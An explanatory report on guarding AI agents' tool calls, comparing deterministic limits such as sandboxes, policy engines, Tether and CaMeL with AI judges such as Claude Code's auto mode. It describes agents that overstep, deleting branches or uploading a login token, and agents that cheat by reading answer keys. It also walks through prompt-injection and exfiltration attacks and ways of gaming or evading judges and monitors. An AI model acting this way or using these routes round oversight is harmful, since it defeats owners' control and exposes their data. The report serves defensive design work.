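# Combining fixed limits with AI judges in the oversight of AI agents

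## What fixed limits and AI judges are, and how they are stacked

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. At each step, the model either replies in text or calls a tool with arguments it chooses, and the tool's output joins the context for the next step. A single call can delete a database or empty an account, so developers add checks that run before a call takes effect.

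A *hard limit* is a check or barrier applied by code and configuration, without a model's judgment. A *judge* is a second AI model that reads a proposed action in context and returns a verdict on it. Hong and colleagues call these symbolic and neural guardrails. Until recently, hard limits were usually paired with a human who approved actions. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian surveyed 21 production agent systems in April 2026. They counted 16 that confined the agent to a configured scope, 15 that asked a human to approve actions as they came up, and none that trusted a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. But in August, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that a model now replaces the human approver by default in its coding agent on several subscription plans. OpenAI offers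 a similar reviewer for its own coding agent, Codex.

An AI office assistant might have tools to read files, send email and transfer money. Its owner wants it never to email personal data to outsiders, never to pay out more than €2,000 a day, and to stop sending anything once the owner revokes its access. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works through a nearly identical assistant.

### The action gate

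The *action gate* is the point between an agent's proposal and its execution, where an action can go ahead, stop, or pass to a human. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) divide the process into proposing, deciding and executing. The model writes a structured request, choosing from a finite list of action types. A policy checker that contains no language model then compares the request with the user's identity, the scope of the session and other context. If the checker approves, a trusted adapter turns the request into a real tool call. For example, the model can request a transfer of €900 to Acme Ltd, but it has no direct connection to the bank.

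Security engineers call such a gate a reference monitor. It depends on complete mediation, meaning that every operation that matters has to pass through it. If the assistant could also open a browser and log in to the bank, a gate on the transfer tool would protect very little. The *stack* is the full set of checks that an action must pass.

### Hard limits

The bluntest hard limit removes a capability. An owner who never wants the assistant to pay anyone can take away its transfer tool. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs AgentCore, a gateway for agents' tool calls. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a short emergency rule that disables every tool on a gateway at once.

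A *sandbox* leaves the agent's tools in place but restricts which files, programs and networks it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex runs with network access off by default, and on a user's own machine the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace. An office assistant confined to one project's folder cannot open the payroll folder, even if a document it reads contains instructions to do so.

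An *allowlist* names permitted tools, addresses or commands, and a strict allowlist refuses everything else. For example, it might let the assistant write only to addresses in the company directory. Cedar, the policy language behind AWS's gateway, is strict in this sense. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that Cedar denies any request that matches no permit rule.

A numeric cap restricts an amount or a count. One worked example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* forbids transfers once their sum over five minutes reaches 3,000, so that of three transfers of 1,000 the first two go through and the third fails. Caps are the clearest source of a *damage bound*, the most harm an agent can do if every judgment about it is wrong. With a cap of €2,000 a day, a completely hijacked assistant can cost its owner at most €2,000 a day in transfers. (Ray's version caps the daily total for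 each recipient, which bounds the overall loss only if something else restricts the number of recipients.)

A fixed limit can require that one step come before another. The same AWS guide shows a rule that permits a transfer only to an account returned by a balance lookup in the same session within the past hour. This prevents the agent from paying into an account number it has made up.

An instruction in the agent's prompt is not a hard limit, however firmly it is worded. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, which can guide a model but can't guarantee that it will comply. Anthropic's auto mode has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside site, but these are instructions to a judge rather than hard limits in the sense used here, because a model decides whether a given upload counts.

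### Judges

No list of patterns can settle whether an email contains personal data. "The colleague who left in March after her diagnosis" is personal data, though it contains no name or number. A *semantic predicate* is a yes-or-no question like this one, which can be answered only by interpreting meaning. In Ray's version of the assistant, code can check the spending cap and the revocation of access, but the ban on emailing personal data depends on a fallible judge. Bhattarai and Vu argue for hard boundaries but concede that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email.

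A judge's task can be simple. In one prompt from *VEPA* (2026), a model receives the record of an agent's run and judges only the current action, using the user's instruction and the earlier steps as context. The model must return "allow" or "refuse" with a rationale, and must refuse if the behaviour is "too ambiguous to justify allowing".

Designers differ more on what the judge should read. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot talk the judge into a bad decision, and tool results because hostile instructions usually arrive through them. As a result, if the office assistant proposes a payment to an account that the user never mentioned, this judge cannot tell whether the agent found the account number in a file or made it up. The reviewer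 in OpenAI's *Auto-review* reads more, including relevant tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, and can run its own read-only checks. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

A check can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful action that it lets through, and a *false block* is a harmless action that it stops. Ray models a judge as a score with a threshold, where the gate flags any action whose score reaches the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones, and reducing both errors beyond a certain point requires better information or a better judge. A false block need not be very disruptive, though. In Claude Code, a denial goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another route.

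### Deterministic, correct and coarse

People often praise hard limits as deterministic and criticise them as crude, but both descriptions need some care. A check is deterministic if the same input always gives the same answer. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, says Cedar gives the same request the same answer regardless of what happened before.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. AWS's introduction to Cedar requires refunds to be "$500 or less" but enforces this with the condition that the amount be less than 500, so a refund of exactly $500 always fails. Larger errors are just as repeatable. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Designers also choose what happens when a check breaks. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let an action through if the gate's own code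 crashes, which avoids false blocks but risks misses.

Fixed rules can also be fine-grained. Plain Cedar evaluates one request at a time, so it cannot express "get approval before acting" or "stay under a running total". AWS's newer language, Dogwood, adds conditions on the session's history, so an owner can make each approval valid for exactly one transfer. However, AWS warns that whoever calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier and can reset a count by starting a new session, so a cap on a running total may not limit the damage.

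An AI judge's verdicts do not have to vary from run to run. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial model services can give varying answers even at temperature zero, the setting at which a model always picks its most probable next word. The main reason, in a passage that Simon Willison quotes, is that the load on the server changes how many requests it processes together. Thinking Machines released code that addresses this. A judge running on such code could return the same verdict on the same email every time, but it would still be a judge, because the verdict would come from a model's interpretation. The owner could not tell from the configuration how it would judge the email if one sentence were reworded. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing the behaviour of its deterministic layers as fixed by configuration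 and code, "not model judgment".

### Orders of combination

The simplest way to combine checks is to let any layer block. Cedar does this among its own rules, where a single matching "forbid" overrides any number of "permits". One AWS example applies the principle to a mixed stack, allowing a transfer only if the running total is under a cap, a content scan finds no account numbers in the request's text, and the caller is not in a blocked group. A harmful action then runs only if every layer misses it, so adding a layer can lower the miss rate but not raise it. The opposite holds for false blocks, because one mistaken layer is enough to stop a harmless action. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* calls for one half of this arrangement, in which "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse."

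In a different arrangement, actions that a rule approves skip the judge. Claude Code's auto mode lets file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder run without consulting the classifier. This saves time and prevents the classifier from wrongly blocking those actions. But if the rule approves something harmful, the judge can't block it. For example, an office assistant whose transfers under €50 skip the judge can make forty transfers of €49 without any of them being checked. Anthropic disables some of its users' own approval rules in auto mode, such as one that allows every command starting with "python", because they would let the commands most capable of doing damage skip the classifier.

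The judge may also grant exceptions to a limit. In OpenAI's Auto-review, the agent works inside a sandbox and asks when it needs to cross the boundary, and a reviewer model answers in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted someone. However, the sandbox no longer guarantees any limit the reviewer can waive, and OpenAI states that Auto-review "is not a deterministic security guarantee".

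Anthropic has published figures for a system in which a second layer can overturn the first layer's blocks, although both layers are models. A fast first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass re-examines whatever the first one flagged. Adding the second pass cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The exact rates for such a small set are uncertain, but misses also rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

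Finally, either layer may *escalate*, or pass the decision to a human. *POLAR* (2026) separates the verdict from its consequence, so the same finding can veto an action, prompt a request for confirmation, or just be logged. In the sample policies of *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), a rule alone sends payments over a threshold to a human, while a rule and a model's assessment together send destructive commands. Fixed rules can also serve as a check on the judge. For example, Claude Code stops and turns to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

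Whether an escalation stops a harmful action depends on how a human answers it, so a judge's measured miss rate can vary greatly with how evaluators count escalations. One of Yang's judges escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review. Its miss rate was 1.4% with those counted as caught and 9.8% with them counted as not stopped. The lower rate is realistic only if reviewers are attentive. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, but the rate hardly suggests that users read them closely.

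### The multiplication argument

Much of the appeal of stacking is that two checks can together miss far fewer harmful actions than either would alone. Suppose 1,000 harmful actions reach the office assistant's gate, where either layer can block an action, and that the rule and the judge each miss 10%. The rule lets 100 through. If the judge's errors are independent of the rule's, the judge misses 10% of those 100, and ten harmful actions run. The *joint miss* rate, the share of harmful actions that every check lets through, is then 1%. Yang makes the same argument with measured rates, saying that a rule layer that misses 13.4% and a judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%.

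The weak step is the assumption that the judge misses only 10% of what the rule has already missed. In general,

P(both miss) = P(rule misses) × P(judge misses, given that the rule missed),

and the last factor can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the judge fails on exactly the cases that the rule failed on, all 100 actions run and the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as for either check alone. It cannot be worse than that, because a stack in which any layer may block never misses more than its best layer does.

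Two checks have *correlated* failures when they miss the same cases more often than their separate miss rates predict. This can happen even if they share no code. For example, a forged €900 invoice in the name of a real supplier, with new bank details, could get past both the cap and an AI judge because the amount is under the cap and the invoice reads like ordinary business. Yang measured how often pairs of checks both missed the same case, using 1,119 labelled actions. For some pairs the rate was close to the product of their separate miss rates, and for others it was several times higher.

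Requiring both checks to approve an action also increases false blocks. If each check wrongly stops 10% of harmless actions, independently of the other, the stack stops 19% of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If one approval is enough, as when a rule's approval skips the judge or the judge can waive the rule, the results are reversed, and the stack misses 19% of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Designers reduce these misses by writing the approving rule so narrowly that it almost never approves anything harmful. The miss rates of a rule and a judge can multiply only on actions that both have examined, and in OpenAI's snapshot the reviewer examined 7.2% of actions.

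### What is in dispute

People who accept all of this still divide the work between rules and judges differently. They disagree about what a rule can settle. Ray proves which policies a gate can enforce exactly, given reliable answers to its semantic predicates, but the email policy depends on a predicate for which no such answers exist. Only a study of real requirements can show how many resemble the spending cap and how many resemble the email policy. People also disagree about the drawbacks of strict limits. A limit tight enough to stop the forged invoice would stop many genuine ones, and Trębacz and colleagues report that users frustrated by restrictions switch them off altogether. Finally, people disagree about whether rules and judges fail on the same cases, which determines whether a stack works much better than its best layer alone.

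## The case for letting fixed limits carry the guarantee

One way to divide the work is to have code check whatever it can and to use the judge only as an adviser, not as the boundary. People who hold this view accept that judges stop many harmful actions. But they want a guarantee that certain actions can't happen, whatever the agent reads or proposes, and they think only a hard limit can provide one. A prominent advocate is Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term *prompt injection* for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. For example, a supplier's PDF that the office assistant summarises might contain a line of white text with instructions to forward its owner's inbox to a stranger.

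Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) was unconvinced because protections that rely on AI are "non-deterministic by nature", and wanted coding agents to run in a deterministic sandbox by default. But developers can make a judge's verdicts repeatable, so deliberate attempts to fool the judge are a stronger ground for objection than randomness.

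### Persuasion and persistence

A language model receives its owner's instructions and an attacker's text as a single stream of tokens. The markers that show who is speaking are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. Bhattarai and Vu use this to derive a theorem about learned classifiers that tell commands from data by content alone. For any such classifier, there is some attacker-written text that it has a nonzero probability of treating as a trusted instruction. The theorem covers judges that read the same stream. But a spending cap compares two numbers, so an invoice's wording doesn't affect the result.

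The proof is only a sketch, and its conclusion is weak because it doesn't establish how hard such a text is to find. It also applies less directly to Anthropic's judge, which never sees tool results, so an attacker has to reach it through the agent's own tool calls. But there is evidence that the weakness matters in practice. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes work by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models infer the speaker largely from the style of the text. When they reworded injected text to look less like a model's own reasoning, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have noticed little difference.

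Text can also sway a judge without containing a hidden command. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Vansh Wahi describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's prompt to get higher marks from a judge. The judge favoured explanations that used certain keywords, so the model rewrote the prompt to put them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defects.

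The second objection concerns repeated attempts. A detector that catches 99% of attacks sounds good, but Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be

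1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Real attempts are not independent. Resending a text that the judge has already refused may achieve nothing, whereas an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula suggests.

Recent models have made these attacks much harder. Willison reports that about 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode. Even if those 720 attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4% (at 95% confidence). They came from only 72 scenarios, so the uncertainty is larger, and testing a fixed set of scenarios gives only weak evidence about an attacker who invents a new one. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported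 an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time. The agent unpacked an archive and ran ordinary-looking code, which loaded a malicious file from the archive in place of a standard Python module. In a few runs the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

This argument depends on an attacker searching for the 1% of cases that a judge misses. Nobody does this with accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, which Willison separates from attacks. A judge that catches most dangerous commands may therefore be very useful against accidents, and Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval.

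People can also audit a rule. An owner can read a cap before deploying it and, after a failure, find the line responsible. Bhattarai and Vu therefore want the trusted part of the system to be small: a parser, a policy engine, a component that labels data, the tool adapters and a log that nobody can rewrite. None of these contains a language model. When the gate refuses something, the log records which labels triggered the refusal.

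### The Command Gate

Bhattarai and Vu call their version of the action gate the Command Gate. Formally, it has four parts: a finite set of action types *A*, a type system for their parameters, a set of policy predicates, and an authorization function σ. For each proposal, σ takes the action type, the parameters and the context, and returns "allow" or "deny". The context includes the user's identity, the session and the labels on the data involved.

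The theorem requires that the function σ be deterministic, that it contain no language model, and that every action pass through it. If all three conditions hold, no sequence of model outputs can cause the system to execute an action outside *A* or one for which σ returns "deny".

In the paper's example, a research assistant can retrieve and read documents, write to memory and send email. One policy forbids emailing anything labelled "confidential" unless a separate, logged action has declassified it. A retrieved PDF contains a hidden instruction to email the user's private login key to the attacker. The attack works completely on the model, which proposes the email, but the key is labelled "confidential" and nobody has declassified it, so σ returns "deny".

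The theorem follows almost immediately from its conditions, so in practice it serves as a list of what a developer has to verify. Complete mediation is probably the hardest item on that list. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of a real sandbox with 66 commands that it should have refused. Five took effect. Three of them deleted files inside the workspace, and one silently deleted a decoy file outside it, on a different drive. The fifth result was less clear because of scratch files that the agent had made for itself. In their model of the sandbox, the researchers had wrongly assumed that it would refuse to delete any file that it refused to write.

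Bhattarai and Vu propose targets for their design, including fewer than 5% false blocks and less than a 10% loss in task success, but they do not report measurements of it.

### CaMeL

A gate that forbids emailing confidential text needs a record of where the text came from. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, tracks this by separating the agent's plan from the data it handles. Willison describes it as an improvement on his earlier proposal, the Dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, a *privileged* model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted content. A *quarantined* model with no tools reads it instead.

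The pattern has a gap. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address. If an attacker has planted instructions in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the wrong person.

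CaMeL closes the gap in four steps:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program, calling the quarantined model whenever it needs to extract something from untrusted text.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. An address extracted from an email inherits the email's untrusted status.
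4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might let email go to a known address and require the user's approval for any other.

The quarantined model can still make mistakes, but nothing it writes can remove a tag, so its mistakes do not authorize an action. However, the guarantee covers only the distinctions that the tags record. If the planted text replaced Bob's address with another trusted colleague's, a policy that checks only whether the recipient is trusted would allow the document to be sent.

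The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and people who face constant approval requests may start approving everything. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

### Tether

CaMeL can check a call to "send email" because that tool's function is known in advance. A coding agent runs shell commands, and it may be hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. Snowflake's Cortex agent, for example, treated commands beginning with "cat", which normally just displays a file, as safe to run without approval. Attackers hid an instruction to download and run code inside such a command. Willison cites this case as a reason to distrust allowlists of command patterns, even though they are deterministic,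 and to prefer sandboxes that operate outside the agent.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), also mainly from Google DeepMind, instead runs each command first and checks afterwards whether its effects are allowed. It executes the command in a temporary layer over the file system, records its calls to the operating system and holds its network requests at a proxy. From these records it infers a sequence of abstract actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that file", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether commits the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

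In one example, an agent has access to a confidential inventory and a harmless status report. It uploads the report, which is fine. It then overwrites the report with the inventory, and Tether gives the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. When the agent runs exactly the same upload command again, Tether blocks it. A rule based only on the command's text would have to treat both uploads the same way.

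The policy is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of their 24-rule policy. One is that data labelled "secret" never leaves the local machine, however many allowed actions the agent chains together. These proofs concern abstract actions, so they protect a real computer only if Tether infers the right abstract actions from what it records. The researchers tested that step extensively but did not prove it correct. They had an adversarial agent try to get past the monitor on ten tasks, and its success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of the monitor as they fixed the gaps it exposed. They argue that the monitor has an advantage over a judge because each bypass has a specific cause that a programmer can remove.

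The main evaluation replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest (system administration) and LinuxArena (software engineering). In the harmful runs, an agent pursued a malicious side task alongside its assigned one. The evaluation compared Tether with an open-source implementation of Claude Code's auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. Auto mode was tested both with its default rules and with Tether's policy supplied as text.

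| Check | Harmful runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmful runs blocked, LinuxArena | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 145 of 145 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Auto mode, default rules | 173 of 199 | 142 of 145 | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, given the policy | 164 of 199 | 143 of 145 | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Overall, Tether blocked all 344 harmful runs and 4.7% of the 1,590 harmless ones. Most of its 74 false blocks involved unrequested edits to protected files, which an owner might well want to know about. Another 17 occurred because a broad text search opens every file it covers, including secret ones. Tether can't determine whether the agent used their contents, so it treats the secret files as read and restricts what the agent does next.

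The perfect block rate applies only to "in-scope" runs, in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model. It excludes runs that involved background processes or databases, which Tether can't yet follow in detail but can block entirely. It also excludes runs that contained purely semantic attacks, such as sabotaging code in a file that the agent was allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs need an AI model to read the content, and no formal monitor could handle them.

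The 344 out of 344 result is evidence that Tether enforces its policy on the attacks it can represent, but not that it would stop every attack in the benchmarks. The comparison with auto mode also favours Tether, because the researchers selected runs that Tether could model. They also refined the policy, with a language model's help, by testing successive versions on benchmark runs, so the 4.7% may understate false blocks on unfamiliar work. Even so, auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts. Watching effects helps there because even a more careful reading of the command would not reveal what the script would do.

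### The judge as adviser

Sistla and colleagues suggest adding trusted classifiers to cover semantic attacks, but any guarantee then holds only if the classifier is right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi proposes limiting the authority of such a model by demoting the judge "from oracle to advisor". In Wahi's systems, one model proposes an edit to a prompt, a judge reviews it, and code decides whether to apply it. These systems improve prompts rather than approve an agent's purchases or emails, but the problem of how much authority to give the judge is similar.

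Five mechanical layers surround the judge:

- Sandboxes keep the agent under test away from stored answers. Before Wahi added them, agents found the answer key and scored 100% on a set of contract tasks where their honest score was 68.1%.
- The models that diagnose problems and draft edits have no tools and no memory between rounds, and no component can both propose a change and apply it.
- Before the judge sees an edit, code checks its size, looks for instructions to use tools, and confirms that the edited prompt still has the required format.
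- Some test cases stay hidden from the models that write and review edits.
- Each test set includes a "canary", a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating.

If M is the result of the mechanical checks and T is the judge's verdict, each 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, the system applies an edit only when M × T = 1. The judge can therefore stop an edit by rejecting it, but can't overturn a mechanical rejection.

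Over about fifty rounds, the mechanical gates rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and the judge but then made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The system caught them only because it measured the results and could undo the changes, so they are a problem for any gate that decides in advance. Tether can similarly undo changes to files. An office assistant can't undo a bank transfer, so a gate on payments has to rely on information available beforehand.

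Wahi lists three failure modes that have no mechanical fix. One is misjudging severity, as when a judge failed an agent for overlooking a stray semicolon, although the agent had correctly flagged an unlawful three-year contract term in the same clause. Another is rejecting a sound explanation because it lacks an expected phrase. The rule about overrides doesn't help in these cases, because the judge is rejecting good work and no mechanical check can recognise that the work is good.

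### Whether the policy is right

The most serious weakness of this view is that a perfectly enforced policy can still be a bad one. Suppose σ returns "allow" for everything. It is deterministic, it contains no language model, and every action can pass through it, so it satisfies all the conditions of the Command Gate theorem but protects nobody. A more ordinary example is the forged €900 invoice, which passes a €2,000 cap because the cap is working as written.

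*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that records which messages and files may have influenced each action. A rule can then block an outgoing message that depends on both untrusted input and secret data. The guarantee explicitly assumes that the policy faithfully expresses what the user intends, so it does not cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

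Anthropic's web-browsing tool for Claude shows how a reasonable rule can be wrong. Willison recounts that the tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages Claude had already opened. This stopped an attacker from having Claude put private data into a new address. But Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and induced Claude to spell out the user's details by following the links. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer, and every request complied with the rule.

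Proofs like Tether's can expose some errors of this kind, because they test a complicated set of rules against a short statement of what the owner wants to prevent. But someone still has to write that statement, and it can omit something too.

Bhattarai and Vu reply that they never promised more. They distinguish *authorization security*, which means the agent does nothing its policy forbids, from *overall safety*, which means no harm results. They think authorization security requires hard boundaries, but that hard boundaries are not enough for overall safety. They take most seriously the objection that nobody can write an adequate gate, because deciding whether an arbitrary sequence of actions is safe is related to problems that no algorithm can solve. They answer that a judge can't solve this problem either and only guesses at the answer, whereas a gate enforces a policy that people have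 chosen. They accept that cautious policies will sometimes block legitimate work.

This reply only partly succeeds, because a judge can be useful without solving the general problem if it recognises some harmful actions that the written policy allows. The forged invoice might be one of them if the judge knew the supplier's usual bank details. But the reply supports keeping the hard limit as a backstop, since a judge that misses the forgery still can't authorise a payment above the cap.

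Supporters of fixed limits can also argue that rules are easier to repair than judges. Anthropic fixed the browsing tool by removing Claude's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched, which blocked that route however the attack was worded. Retraining a judge to flag alphabetical links might not have stopped the next variation.

Finally, owners can choose limits that don't depend on understanding meaning. Willison argues that data theft through prompt injection requires private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out, and that removing any one of them prevents it. The last is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach by restricting outgoing network requests. Injected instructions can still mislead the model, but it has far fewer ways to send data to an attacker. The mode also removes some functionality, and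 OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says that it "is not meant for everyone".

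## The case for letting a contextual judge decide most actions

The same action can be routine in one session and disastrous in another. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to force-push some work, which overwrites the server's copy of a branch (a parallel version of the code) along with its history. This is fine if only the programmer uses the branch, but it can destroy a week of work if ten colleagues share it. Whether the command is acceptable depends on what the user wanted and whose work it affects, and neither may be clear from the text of the command.

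People who favour judges conclude that a model should decide most of the actions that could do real damage, and that rules should handle only the obvious cases. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge the tradeoff, writing that OpenAI's Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". Of the developers cited here, Anthropic has published the most detail about its own version, Claude Code's auto mode.

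### Why lists fall short

Lists can miss actions they are meant to catch because an agent can express the same action in many ways. Anthropic's configuration guide explains how to require approval for any command that begins with "git push", which uploads code. If the agent writes "git -C folder push" instead, it uploads the same code without triggering the rule. A longer list would catch this variant, but shell commands allow many others.

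Other requirements concern content, which command patterns don't inspect. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code. A classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules, and human labels suggest that the true share is lower. No permission pattern can express "Never commit secrets," for example.

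A rule can also match an action correctly and still lead to the wrong decision. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch between the request and the role. A ban on assigning administrator roles would also have stopped Claude, but it would have blocked the same assignment for an employee who needed that role.

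In *Towards an Agent Operating System*, Steinder and Franke (2026) make the argument more generally. Traditional operating systems enforce policies written in formal languages. The system can always determine whether a policy allows a request, and the program making the request can't influence the answer. Cloud platforms do the same for records with named fields. But an agent's guardrails have to assess prompts, tool arguments and outputs written in ordinary language, and Steinder and Franke say that no formal policy language with decidable evaluation yet exists for these.

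This supports the premise of the case for judges more than its conclusion. Steinder and Franke criticise model-based classifiers for "adding stochasticity to what should be deterministic enforcement", and their research agenda includes a better policy language. Until one exists, they want risk assessment and human involvement. An owner who can't write a rule could also remove the capability. To show that a judge is the best of these options, its supporters need evidence about how well judges work and how serious the drawbacks of the alternatives are.

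### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to prevent accidents. Its internal incident log includes one agent that deleted branches on a server after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster. Both agents were "overeager", meaning that they were trying to help but went further than the user intended, and nobody had attacked them. Anthropic tuned auto mode's classifier to catch this behaviour and honest mistakes, such as an agent mistaking a shared resource for its own. Blocking an action also works if the cause is prompt injection or a model pursuing its own goals.

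Fixed rules run first. If a user or administrator has written a rule that denies an action, Claude Code blocks it before the classifier sees it. The remaining actions fall into three tiers:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files and searching code, run immediately. So do actions that match a user's own narrow approval rules, such as one for a code formatter.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run immediately, because version control lets the user review them later.
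3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier's two stages are the fast and slow passes described earlier, and at launch both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first stage gives only a yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action. If the answer is yes, as it is for few actions, the second stage reads the same material and reasons carefully before deciding. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

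The classifier is prompted to assess an action's actual effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. It also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, it should read "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to make changes.

At launch, more than twenty block rules covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or disturbing other people's work. A short list of exceptions allowed harmless cases, such as installing software packages that the project already declares. Users can edit both lists in ordinary prose. By October 2026, the classifier applied them in this order:

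1. A "hard deny" rule blocks the action whatever the user has asked for.
2. A "soft deny" rule blocks it provisionally.
3. An "allow" rule can lift a soft block.
4. The user's explicit intent can lift any remaining soft block, but only if the user directly described the exact action.

In Anthropic's example, a user who says "clean up the repo" hasn't authorised a force-push, but one who says "force-push this branch" has. The default rules have become looser in at least one respect. In March they blocked direct pushes to a project's main branch, but by October they allowed them in the repository where the user was working. They still blocked force-pushes and uploads that contain secrets.

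After a denial, Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. If the agent keeps trying, Claude Code stops it after three consecutive denials or twenty in total. If no user is present to take over, as in an automated run, the process ends.

This limit is a fixed rule, so the agent can't argue with it, but it counts only the attempts that the classifier catches. Suppose each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the miss rate that Anthropic measured at launch. An agent that kept trying would then succeed before its third consecutive denial

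1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

of the time. In practice, a model that has just refused a command will probably refuse it again, so simple repetition should work less often than this. Rewording the command might work more often.

### Why the agent's own words are withheld

Anthropic withholds the agent's prose and its tool results so that neither can sway the classifier. The agent might write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", for example, and the classifier could allow the action on that basis. When Anthropic tested including the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier caught fewer overeager actions, perhaps because a longer record gives the agent more chances to influence the decision. Showing the classifier only tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

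If a file instructs the agent to send a project's passwords to a web address, the classifier sees the attempted upload but not the file. The user didn't request the upload, which is normally reason enough to block it. A separate scanner checks tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones. To succeed, an attack therefore has to evade the scanner, mislead the agent and produce an action that looks like something the user wanted.

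When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives its instructions as a user message, so everything it does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, and reviews the second agent's actions before the results return to the first agent.

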